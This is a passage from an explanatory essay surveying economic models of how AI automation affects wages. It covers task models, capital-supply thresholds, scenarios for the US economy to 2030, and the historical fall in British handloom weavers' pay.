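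#### What new problems cost

In Garicano's model, entrepreneurs can add to the stock of problems by creating new ones at a cost of C each. He calls C a packaging cost, the cost of turning a messy need into a job that an AI can attempt. It includes specifying the job, supplying the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

In the example, the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.80 on average. If the cost of creating a problem, C, is less than 0.80, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until all the computing power is in use. The price of a problem is then C, and the rent on computing power is 0.80 − C. This rent is positive, so people's time is valuable again. If C is 0.80 or more, nobody creates new problems, and people who know less than the AI are out of work. Garicano concludes that people will be displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous,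 there is more computing power than problems, and new problems cost too much to create.

His condition guarantees a positive wage, but the wage may be very low. The worker in the example, who gets advice from AI, earns 60 percent of the rent on computing power:

wage = 0.6 × (0.80 − C)

If C is 0.40, the worker earns 0.24 a day, and if C is 0.70, only 0.06. Before AI, the worker earned 0.45, because problems were free and there were more of them than people could attempt. Once problems have to be created, the worker earns at least that much only if C is below about 0.05. C must therefore be much lower for the worker to gain from AI than for the worker to have a job.

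The expert earns 1.50 whatever C is. An expert's pay depends on how much their help adds to what the AI could do with the same problem, so the cost of the problem cancels out. A shortage of problems mainly hurts people who know less than the AI.

Garicano also assumes that the cost of creating a problem never rises, as on a flat list, where the next problem is always as good as the last. If entrepreneurs package the easiest needs first, each new problem will cost more than the one before. As computing power grows, C will then rise toward 0.80, and the rent on computing power and the worker's wage will both fall toward zero. Better AI would counteract this by making each attempt more valuable and perhaps by doing some of the packaging. Garicano thinks policy can also help by improving access to data and settling who is liable for mistakes.

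#### A case in which everyone loses

The expert earns 1.50 only if there are enough hard problems to keep all the experts busy. In the example, that takes at least two problems per person per day. Suppose there is only one, and nobody can create more. Before AI, one was enough, because people attempted only about 0.76 per person per day and the solvers were busy helping.

With free autonomous AI, the four-fifths of people who can solve fewer problems than the AI have no work. The others compete for a limited number of hard problems, which lowers their pay too. Even the most knowledgeable person's wage falls, from 1.58 to about 1.05, while total output rises by more than a third. Wages fall for everyone because problems are in short supply, even though each solved problem is worth as much as before.

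### Harder problems and less valuable ones

These models also take people's knowledge as given, although many people learn by doing the routine work that AI might take over. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models how tacit knowledge passes between generations and finds that competitive firms automate more early-career work than is good for society. In the two-part example, if people's strong skill fell from 0.8 to 0.6 because they had less practice, the wage would fall from 0.62/c to 0.37/c, a larger drop than when the machine's weak skill improves to 0.5.

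Ide and Talamàs's model assumes that every solved problem has the same value, and this is its most important assumption for whether the remaining work is worth less. In slides presenting the model, they state that all projects are identical at the outset. Problems turn out to differ in difficulty, but a hard one is worth no more than an easy one, and the price of a solved problem doesn't fall however many the machines solve. People who help machines would earn 0.31/c instead of 0.62/c if the problems that machines pass on were worth half as much as the others, and 1.23/c if they were worth twice as much. A problem's value need not depend on its difficulty, since a hard problem may be a minor annoyance or an incurable disease.

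The problems in the ranked list differ in value. Suppose 100 people have the skills from the two-part example and can combine partial solutions with machines. An attempt takes a person a year, a consultation takes half a year, and the list's values are in thousands of dollars. Without machines, people attempt the top 100 problems. A person has a 24 percent chance of solving the hundredth, which is worth $100,000, so the wage is $24,000.

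On the steep list, each problem is worth 1 less than the one before, and the 200th is worth nothing. If machines that cost nothing to use attempt every problem on this list, they leave 146 for people to solve. Those problems take 73 person-years of work, but 100 people are available, so the wage falls to zero even though output quadruples.

If the value of problems falls more slowly down the list, by $200 from one to the next instead of $1,000, people don't have time for all the problems the machines pass to them. They choose the 200 most valuable, the last of which is worth about $65,000. A person can attempt two such problems a year and has a 62 percent chance of solving each, so the wage rises to about $80,000.

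## Models of an economy where machines can do nearly all work

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that when only a few tasks still need a person, those tasks may pay very little, even if the economy can't do without them, because so many people are free to do them.

### When labor stops being scarce

In their model, production consists of complementary tasks, and a worker and a machine are equally good at any task both can do. The model ranks tasks by complexity, which is the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot. Tasks are much smaller than jobs. Teaching economics, for instance, includes planning a lecture and noticing puzzled faces. Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, and that limit rises as computing improves.

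Suppose there are ten units of machines and one of labor, and machines can do 80 percent of tasks. Each automated task gets 12.5 units of machine time, and each human task gets 5 units of labor. Human work is scarcer, so it pays more. Now suppose machines can do 95 percent of tasks. If people did only the remaining 5 percent, each of those tasks would get 20 units of labor, while each automated task would get about 10.5 units of machine time. Some people can therefore earn more by moving to automated tasks, and they do so until every task gets 11 units of labor and machine time combined. Workers on automated tasks earn what a machine earns, and because workers are interchangeable, those on tasks that no machine can do earn the same.

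The change comes when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Here that share is 10/11, or 91 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how hard it is to substitute other tasks for the human ones. With this stock of machines and very strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2), wages rise until machines do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches the threshold.

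### Whether capital keeps up with automation

More machines raise the threshold, so the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to saving. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage must lie between two limits. One is the wage if the stock of machines never grows, and the other is the wage if the stock grows instantly until its return falls to the lowest that savers will accept. They start with 61 percent of tasks automated, 4.6 units of machines and a wage of about 1.40. From there, their formulas give the following limits.

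| Share of tasks automated | Wage if the stock of machines never grows | Wage if it grows instantly | Machines needed for the higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.2 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,900 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | unlimited |

Enough machines can raise the wage enormously as long as one task in a hundred still needs a person. Once no task does, the wage falls to 0.50, which is what one unit of machines earns when labor is no longer scarce, however much people save.

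The outcome therefore depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. They may, since a brain can do only so much computation, and in that case machines eventually do every task. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's settings, if the share of tasks that need a person shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. If it shrinks by 9 percent a year, wages grow by 18 percent, the fastest possible rate. At 15 percent, wage growth slows to 6 percent, although output still grows by 18 percent. Above 18 percent, tasks are automated faster than saving can build up capital, and the wage falls permanently to 0.50. These growth rates are high because the model assumes that a machine can produce half its own cost in output every year.

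When full automation takes 20 years in the simulation, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough machines have accumulated to make labor scarce again.

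The very high wages in the table might not last, even if some tasks are hard to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that if people can build a machine for every kind of work at some price, rising wages will eventually make each one worth building. A wage of 1,134 would justify building very expensive machines. The floor of 0.50 can rise, however, if AI also speeds up invention, because each machine then produces more and the wage rises with what a machine earns.

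### What it would cost to replace a person

Restrepo drops the assumption that machines are as good as people at every task they can do. In his model, AI can do all work, but some tasks take far more computing power than others. He also assumes computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its price, does too. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, so the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

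All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did it, its supply would be fixed, and its price would rise without limit as the economy grew. Replacing a person takes a finite amount of computing power, so computers would eventually be cheaper. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because a trading partner that grows large enough will make everything, including what the smaller partner specializes in. People can still do bottleneck work, but alongside AI.

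As with the doctor in Smith's example, the cost of replacing a person caps their pay. Suppose a unit of computing power rents for $2 an hour, and replacing a technician takes 20 units when she repairs power lines and 5 when she does paperwork. She does only repairs and earns $40 an hour, the cost of the 20 units. Replacing a restaurant host would also take 20 units, but if hosts earn $25 an hour, restaurants keep them because computing power would cost $40. People can therefore keep doing supplementary work only while they are paid less than the cost of the computing power that could do it.

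Better software doesn't necessarily lower these wages. If software became twice as efficient at every task, replacing the technician would take half as many units, but each unit would produce and earn twice as much, so she would still earn $40. Her wage would fall if software improved faster at repairing power lines than at other work.

Restrepo reaches opposite conclusions about the level of wages and labor's share of income. Labor's share falls toward zero because wages stop growing while output grows with computing power. He cites estimates that a brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that total computing power could eventually reach 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, eight billion brains would do only about 10^28 operations a second, a negligible fraction of that total.

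However, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. The proof resembles Ide and Talamàs's argument about rehiring everyone in their old jobs. If 1 percent of workers earned less in the AI economy than the same group used to produce, moving them to a zone without AI would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Like Ide and Talamàs's argument, the proof fails if workers also need something scarce, such as land. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

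#### Higher than before, and lower than today

This seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but the two papers compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from a "pre-AGI" economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is also the same without any automation as after full automation, at 0.50. The collapse they describe is a fall from 1.40, the wage when many machines already complement people's work.

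Wages can fall far below today's level without falling below what they would be in an economy without machines. People who left today for a zone without AI would want to take their current equipment, but that equipment might earn more elsewhere.

How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, although some groups' wages fall temporarily. If software is the limit, firms automate a task as soon as they can, and total wages can drop suddenly. Each group's wages fall when software becomes able to do the last task that only that group could do.

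### When work produces the data that automates it

Restrepo takes as given how hard each task is for machines. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve at a task as the economy does more of it, because the work produces data to train them. People who do a task therefore help to train the machines that replace them.

The boundary task costs the same whether people or machines do it, so the wage equals what a machine earns divided by the number of people it could replace at that task. If a machine earns 100 a day and could replace 50 people there, the wage is 2 a day. If machines become a hundred times better at everything, each earns 10,000 and could replace 5,000 people, so the wage is still 2. If they become only ten times better at the boundary task but a hundred times better at the rest, each still earns 10,000 but could replace only 500 people, so the wage rises to 20. Wages keep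 growing only if machines keep improving faster at their best tasks than at their worst.

When buyers need a balanced mix of tasks, they keep buying the tasks machines are bad at. Data on those tasks accumulates and the machines catch up, so wages rise at first and then stagnate. When buyers can easily substitute one task for another, they switch to the tasks machines do best. Data then accumulates on those tasks, which widens the gap between what machines do well and what they do badly. In this case wages grow without limit, provided tasks differ enough in how much machines learn from data.

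Wages stagnate unless the elasticity of substitution between tasks exceeds 1/η, where η is the percentage by which machines improve at a task when they have 1 percent more data. In most of the simulations η is 0.2, so the elasticity has to be above 5. Wages therefore stagnate both when tasks are complements and when they are moderate substitutes.

A high elasticity may not keep wages rising if data from one task makes machines better at others. If these spillovers connect all tasks, directly or through a chain, the economy approaches full automation and wages stagnate, whatever the elasticity. Computer scientists still disagree about how well AI systems transfer skills from one field to another.

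Automating the last tasks could take a very long time. With η at 0.2 and a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so it halves each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. Machines could do these tasks, but they earn more on others.

### When the remaining work is physical

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, assume that machines take over only work that people can do remotely. People keep the work that must be done in person, including surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labor. The two kinds of work are complements, so more intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains unless physical work expands too. They call these diminishing gains intelligence saturation.

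Their main simulation holds the stocks of AI and physical equipment fixed while AI takes over more of the remote tasks. Their formulas and baseline numbers give the following path.

| Remote tasks done by AI | People in physical work | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

At first, plentiful AI output makes physical work more valuable, and wages rise. Later, so many people share the same equipment that an extra worker adds less, and wages fall. Wages end a fifth below their peak but slightly above where they started.

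This doesn't show how likely such a fall is, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline numbers to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. One is the weight of physical work in total output, and raising it from 0.20 to 0.35 makes wages rise without a later fall. Doubling the stock of physical equipment also raises wages.

In the baseline, wages no longer fall if AI capital grows during the five years that automation takes, even if it only doubles every two years. But if buyers can also easily replace physical goods and services with virtual ones, wages at that pace do fall before full automation and recover slowly afterward. Easy substitution still brings larger gains in the very long run, because wages can then grow as long as AI does. When physical and virtual work are complements, the gains are limited. With the baseline numbers, even unlimited AI would raise the final wage only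 from 0.70 to about 4.8.

All this assumes that robots improve much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. If robots became cheap and capable enough to do physical work too, people would have no other kind of work to move into.

### What the last human task is worth

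In most of these models, the wage depends on the cost of a machine that could do the work instead, whereas with the ranked list of problems it depended on how far down the list people had to go.

| Model | What the marginal human task pays | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, past the threshold | What one machine earns | More productive machines, or enough of them to make labor scarce again |
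| Restrepo | At most, the earnings of the computing power that would replace the person | Computing power that earns more in other uses |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | What a machine earns, divided by the number of people it could replace at the boundary task | Machines that improve faster at their best tasks than at their worst |
| Kording and Marinescu | The output of one more person in physical work | More physical equipment and, up to a point, more AI |

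In the first three, more machines don't by themselves push the wage toward zero, because these models have constant returns and no fixed factor.

Labor income can also shrink because jobs disappear. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks drawn at random, and machines can do 99 percent of tasks, about 10 percent of jobs still need a person. Near full automation, total labor income shrinks at the same rate as the number of jobs that still need a person, so most of the loss falls on people who no longer have a job.

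### Work that is valuable because a person does it

The limit that machines put on wages disappears if buyers will accept only a person. In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. People stay scarce when machines make everything else abundant. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to this sector. He compares this change to the shift of 40 percent of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

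Korinek and Suh include a similar category, "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If there are enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. Machines then take over everything except human services, on which buyers spend 5 percent of their income. If all of that spending goes to workers, output has to grow twelvefold, to 1,200, before they earn 60 again. If the share is 1 percent, output has to grow sixtyfold. Workers could then buy far more machine-made goods, but an hour of another person's time would still cost about an hour's pay.

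The share of spending that goes to human services might shrink as people get richer. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats long after cars and motorboats took over most of their uses. Total spending on them has gone up and down without approaching zero, although they now provide a much smaller share of transport. If spending on human services behaved the same way, economic growth would do little to raise wages. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as work that people might keep, but say that economic theory can't predict what it will pay.

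Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He asks whether the patient would still insist on a person, and whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his view, enough computing power can make up for the missing human, so these jobs are expensive but not impossible to automate. Korinek and Suh add that keeping human judges may become hard to justify if AI judges are clearly fairer, and that people may one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

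Even when people really do prefer a human, too many workers may compete to meet that demand. A town may pay its ten best live musicians well, but people who have lost other work will also want to perform. If audiences see the performers as interchangeable, the value of the least valuable performance sets everyone's pay, as the noisy pipe did for the plumbers. If audiences care who is playing, the favorites can earn a great deal while the rest earn little. For workers as a whole to earn high wages, there would have to be strong demand for a very large number of human performances, lessons and visits.

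Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate this for their scenario in which full automation takes 20 years. A government that wants the fastest possible wage growth starts to hold automation back in year 14, and wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost everything it could have produced.

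## What models with measured inputs predict for wages

The examples so far mostly use illustrative numbers. Some economists have built similar models with measured inputs, such as how much people already use AI at work and what skills each job requires. They still make assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a task model to follow the American economy to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. AI doesn't directly affect the work of the rest, such as builders and cleaners. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

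Korinek and colleagues start from mid-2026. They estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude that AI is relevant to tasks making up 14 percent of all work. Census surveys of firms suggest that people use AI for about a tenth of that work. Korinek and colleagues then make different assumptions about 2030 in three scenarios.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
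|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the substantial scenario, people therefore use AI in 12 percent of all work. The next table compares each outcome with the path the economy would have followed without AI. Wages grow by 1.67 percent a year on that path, so a wage slightly below it can still be higher than today's.

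| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI and ran the model on the complete responses. In the median result, the average wage was 2.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 13 percent higher.

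### When the average wage falls

If the rental rate of capital didn't change, the wage in the substantial scenario would be 5.5 percent above its no-AI path in 2030. In fact firms need more machines to do the automated work, and they bid up the rental rate by 4.6 percent. Each 1 percent rise in the rate takes about two-thirds of a percent off the wage, because capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. The wage ends up only 1.9 percent above the path. (This figure assumes full employment. The 2.1 percent in the table allows for people who are between jobs.)

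When a machine takes over a task, all the money firms used to pay people for it goes to capital, however little the machine saves. If the saving is small (so-so automation) and investors are slow to build machines, rents on machines rise. The higher rents can cost workers more than the saving is worth, and in that case the average wage falls.

Korinek and colleagues measure how readily capital expands by its supply elasticity, the percentage by which the stock grows when the rental rate rises by 1 percent. The average wage rises only if this elasticity is above approximately

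ε* = (1/0.6) × [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ψ the share of AI use that is automation, ρ the number of new human tasks per automated one, and a the cost saving in logarithms (0.45 for a saving of 36 percent). Because a is in the denominator, small savings make the condition much harder to meet.

In the substantial scenario, the formula implies that the wage rises only if the elasticity is above 1.3. The exact equations put this threshold at about 1.7, and at about 2 in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3, so the wage rises in both scenarios. But if AI saved only about 10 percent on each task in the substantial scenario, the threshold would be about 9. With an elasticity of 3, the wage would then be about 2 percent lower than without AI, although output would be about 6 percent higher.

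The next table shows how the average wage in 2030 changes with the supply of capital when the cost savings stay as they were.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3 (baseline) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1, output is 21 percent higher than without AI, but the average wage is lower than it was in 2026. So AI can cut the cost of a task by more than half and still lower the average wage if it takes over a lot of work before investors can build enough machines.

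The baseline of 3 is half the long-run value that Moll and colleagues used. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose it because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build. That is reasonable for data centers, but the rising AI chip rents that Patel pointed to suggest that even computing equipment can stay scarce for several years. A rising return on capital would be an early sign of lower wages. In the substantial scenario, the annual return after depreciation is 6.5 percent without AI and 7.0 percent in the baseline, and the average wage drops below its no-AI path once the return passes about 7.3 percent.

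### Who is in the average

The average wage covers only people who have jobs, so it can rise because people lose them. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive pay closes half the gap to the level at which everyone would find work each year. Their runs of the extreme scenario with faster and slower adjustment give very different averages. (The first and last figures for labor income follow from their wage and unemployment figures.)

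| How much of the gap closes each year | Cognitive pay | Average wage | Unemployment rate | Total labor income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | +1.6% | 3.1% | +2% |
| Half | −11.5% | +9.7% | 11.9% | +0.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | +11.9% | 15.2% | −1% |

When pay adjusts slowly, firms lay off cognitive workers instead of paying them less. The average wage is highest in the bottom row, where workers' total earnings are lowest.

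Non-cognitive workers gain so much in the extreme scenario because few displaced office workers can move into their jobs. If everyone could move freely, all workers would earn the same wage. With a capital-supply elasticity of 1, the equations imply that this wage would be about 14 percent lower than without AI, even though output would be more than a quarter higher and there would be no shortage of worthwhile problems.

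For wages to fall across the board, workers would have to change occupations faster than investors can build machines. A software engineer may need years to become an electrician, and the stock of capital could grow in that time. Barriers between occupations protect some workers in the short run, and new capital helps all workers in the long run. An across-the-board fall is most likely if displaced workers can quickly learn other jobs while a constraint such as limited electricity supply slows the building of machines.

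Some of the model's omissions make its wage predictions too optimistic. In the model, displaced workers earn the full wage of a new occupation as soon as they find one, although real workers who switch often take large pay cuts. The model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause further layoffs. It also omits the link between economic growth and the return savers demand. Korinek and colleagues say including this link could raise the return on capital substantially, which would lower wages.

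Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that machines don't get better at the work they were already doing before 2024, so it leaves out the deepening of automation, which raises wages without displacing anyone. AI also contributes little to invention in the model, adding only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Robots could take over much of the work that displaced office workers move into, which is largely why the scenarios stop in 2030.

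### When AI lowers the skill a job requires

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, predict much larger gains, mostly for low-paid workers. Their model has 93 groups of occupations, and workers differ in manual, math, social, technical and verbal skills. They use the work histories of Americans in a survey that began in 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. Someone whose skill is one level too low for a task, on a seven-level scale, is about 4 percent less productive at it.

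AI can automate tasks, augment them, or simplify them by lowering the skill they require. A chatbot that drafts legal letters, for example, helps a poor writer more than a good one. Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to rate AI's effect on 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of the time a task takes, can automate 22.4 percent of tasks, and most often lowers the skill required by one level.

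Average wages then rise by 28 percent in the long run, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Augmentation contributes 22 percentage points of the average gain and automation contributes 8. Simplification reduces the gain by 3 points because people learn less from easier work, but without it inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

The wage gain from automation in Althoff and Reichardt's model depends largely on how much they assume automation saves. They take from earlier work by Acemoglu the estimate that AI does an automated task for 27 percent less than a person, and they keep that saving fixed however many machines firms use. Their formula implies that automating 22.4 percent of an occupation's tasks raises its wage by about 7 percent if the price of its output doesn't change. With a saving of 10 percent the wage would rise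 by about 2 percent, and with no saving it would stay the same. So automation can't lower the average wage in this calculation, which leaves out the higher machine rents that could turn the gain into a loss in the model of Korinek and colleagues.

The average wage gain also depends on how easily firms can adopt AI. In the main version of the model, adoption is free. Using 2024 survey data on who uses AI at work, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adoption costs between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, and more for people who learn slowly. Including these costs shrinks the average wage gain from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. The ratio of high to low pay still falls by 15 percent, so losses near the top must offset much of the gain near the bottom. Althoff and Reichardt expect the costs to fall as the technology matures, but their prediction about inequality still depends less on these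 costs than their prediction about average wages does.

Simplification causes crowding even when no one loses a task. When a job gets easier, more people compete for it, as happened with the inventory clerks. In the moderate scenario, architecture and engineering are among the occupations that gain the most workers, and their average wages fall the most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe this as a race between productivity and scarcity. AI makes workers more productive, which raises their pay, but it also makes their expertise less scarce, which lowers it. Newcomers usually gain because they have moved to better jobs. But simplification removes the barriers that protect one group from losses in another. If AI could teach a displaced accountant to do a builder's work, the builder's pay would be less secure.

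### When automation takes over part of a job

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, show why automation can raise one worker's pay and lower another's in the same job. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to do. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others, so pay depends more on how good the worker is at those.

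Suppose an office job consists half of processing records and half of dealing with customers. One clerk is twice as good as average at records and average with customers, and another has the opposite strengths. In Freund and Mann's model, a worker's productivity is a weighted geometric average of their skills, so both clerks are 1.41 times as productive as an average clerk and earn the same. A machine then takes over the records. The first clerk is now as productive as average, a fall of 29 percent, and the second is twice as productive as average, a rise of 41 percent. Any general change in pay for the job is in addition to these changes.

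People tend to choose jobs that use their strengths, so the more of a job AI takes over, the more likely it is to take over what the worker does best. Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average because people can concentrate on what they are better at, but high exposure lowers average wages. The largest gains and the largest losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of those who lose can't avoid the loss by changing jobs, because the other jobs that suit them rely on the same skills and lose value too.

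Freund and Mann compare people's wages and job choices over their careers to estimate what each person is good at. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code. Since economists both code and write, their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write. The results can be sensitive to the details of such estimates. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann found that the people who lost most had left highly exposed office jobs, and that the people who gained most had moved into them.

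In the 2026 version, AI raises the return to social skills and skilled manual work and lowers it for analytical skills. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners. The average effects are small, at most about 3 percent at any level of pay, partly because Freund and Mann assume that machines are only just good enough for every occupation to automate the affected tasks. Firms in the model can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed price, so it also can't show what happens when capital is scarce.

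### Why the predictions differ

| | Korinek and colleagues (substantial) | Althoff and Reichardt (moderate) | Freund and Mann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 12% of all work by 2030 | Almost all tasks, with 22% automated | The share of each kind of task that raters judged fully automatable |
| Saving on an automated task | 36% | 27% | Just enough for every occupation to automate |
| Cost of machines | Rises with demand | Fixed saving compared with labor | Fixed rent |
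| Average wage | +2.1% | +28% | Small rise |
| Who does worst | Cognitive workers | People with strong verbal skills | People who are best at what AI takes over |

The predictions differ in size mostly because they assume different amounts of AI use. Someone who needs a quarter less time for every task can do a third more work, so Althoff and Reichardt's inputs would produce large gains in almost any model with a good supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues look only a few years ahead and assume that people use AI for a small part of their work. Once Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, their average gain is smaller than that in the substantial scenario.

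Predictions about who loses differ because the models use different assumptions about how workers vary. Korinek and colleagues treat all cognitive workers as identical, so the whole group gains or loses together. Freund and Mann let workers in the same occupation have different strengths, and they find that wage effects vary widely within occupations. Althoff and Reichardt add simplification, which helps people with less skill. AI could lower office workers' average pay, narrow the pay gaps among them, and at the same time leave some better off because it took over the part of the job they did badly.

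In all three simulations, manual workers fare relatively well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three model AI that mainly handles information, and none includes cheap robots arriving at the same time.

Parts of these models can be checked against past data. Freund and Mann's model reproduces the rise in the return to social skills in recent decades. Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts fairly well which broad groups of occupations people move between (the correlation with the data is 0.56), but does much worse for detailed occupations (0.20). That matters because displaced workers can lower wages only in the occupations they enter. Past data also can't confirm the ratings of what AI will be able to do. The share of tasks that Althoff and Reichardt count as automatable ranges from 14 percent under slow progress to 37 percent under rapid progress.

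Simulations are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for testing whether they are true. Changing the capital-supply elasticity from 3 to 1 turns a 9.7 percent gain in the average wage into a 9.2 percent loss, so better evidence on how fast investors can build data centers and power plants would narrow the range of predictions considerably. But a simulation can't test a cause of falling wages that it leaves out. All three models assume constant returns to scale, and none includes a limited stock of worthwhile problems, so their predictions of higher average wages aren't evidence against the argument from the ranked list.

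## What past automation did to wages

Historical data reflect causes that a simulation leaves out, but the effects of machines on wages are hard to separate from those of wars, harvests, trade and population growth. Economists have therefore focused on cases where a machine took over one clearly defined job, and on comparisons between places or groups that automation affected to different degrees.

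### Britain's handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines sped up spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours by about 1780 and 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, and plentiful, cheap yarn made their work more valuable. Many former spinners took up weaving. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

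Their pay then collapsed.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers' weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average for all cotton workers | 200 pence | 108 pence |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

A parliamentary committee later calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

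Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' pay on the power loom, which wove cloth in factories. The timing suggests that it was only part of the cause. Their figures imply that pay had already dropped to about 165 pence by 1815, but in 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms, which were hardly faster than handlooms. Even in 1820, factories employed just 11,000 weavers.

Crowding probably explains much of the early fall in wages. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept entering the trade. Employers paid by the piece, and weavers seem to have worked longer hours as the rates fell, which put more cloth on the market. Machines became the deciding factor in the 1820s, when power looms became up to 7.5 times as fast as handlooms. By 1862 only 3,000 handloom weavers were left.

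By 1820 factory jobs paid 25 percent more than handloom weaving, yet few weavers moved. Some historians think weavers were unwilling to give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the shortage of job openings, since no other industry in the region was booming and the factories were not growing fast enough to hire so many people.

### Why cotton wages stayed low

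Output kept growing. Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. But factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

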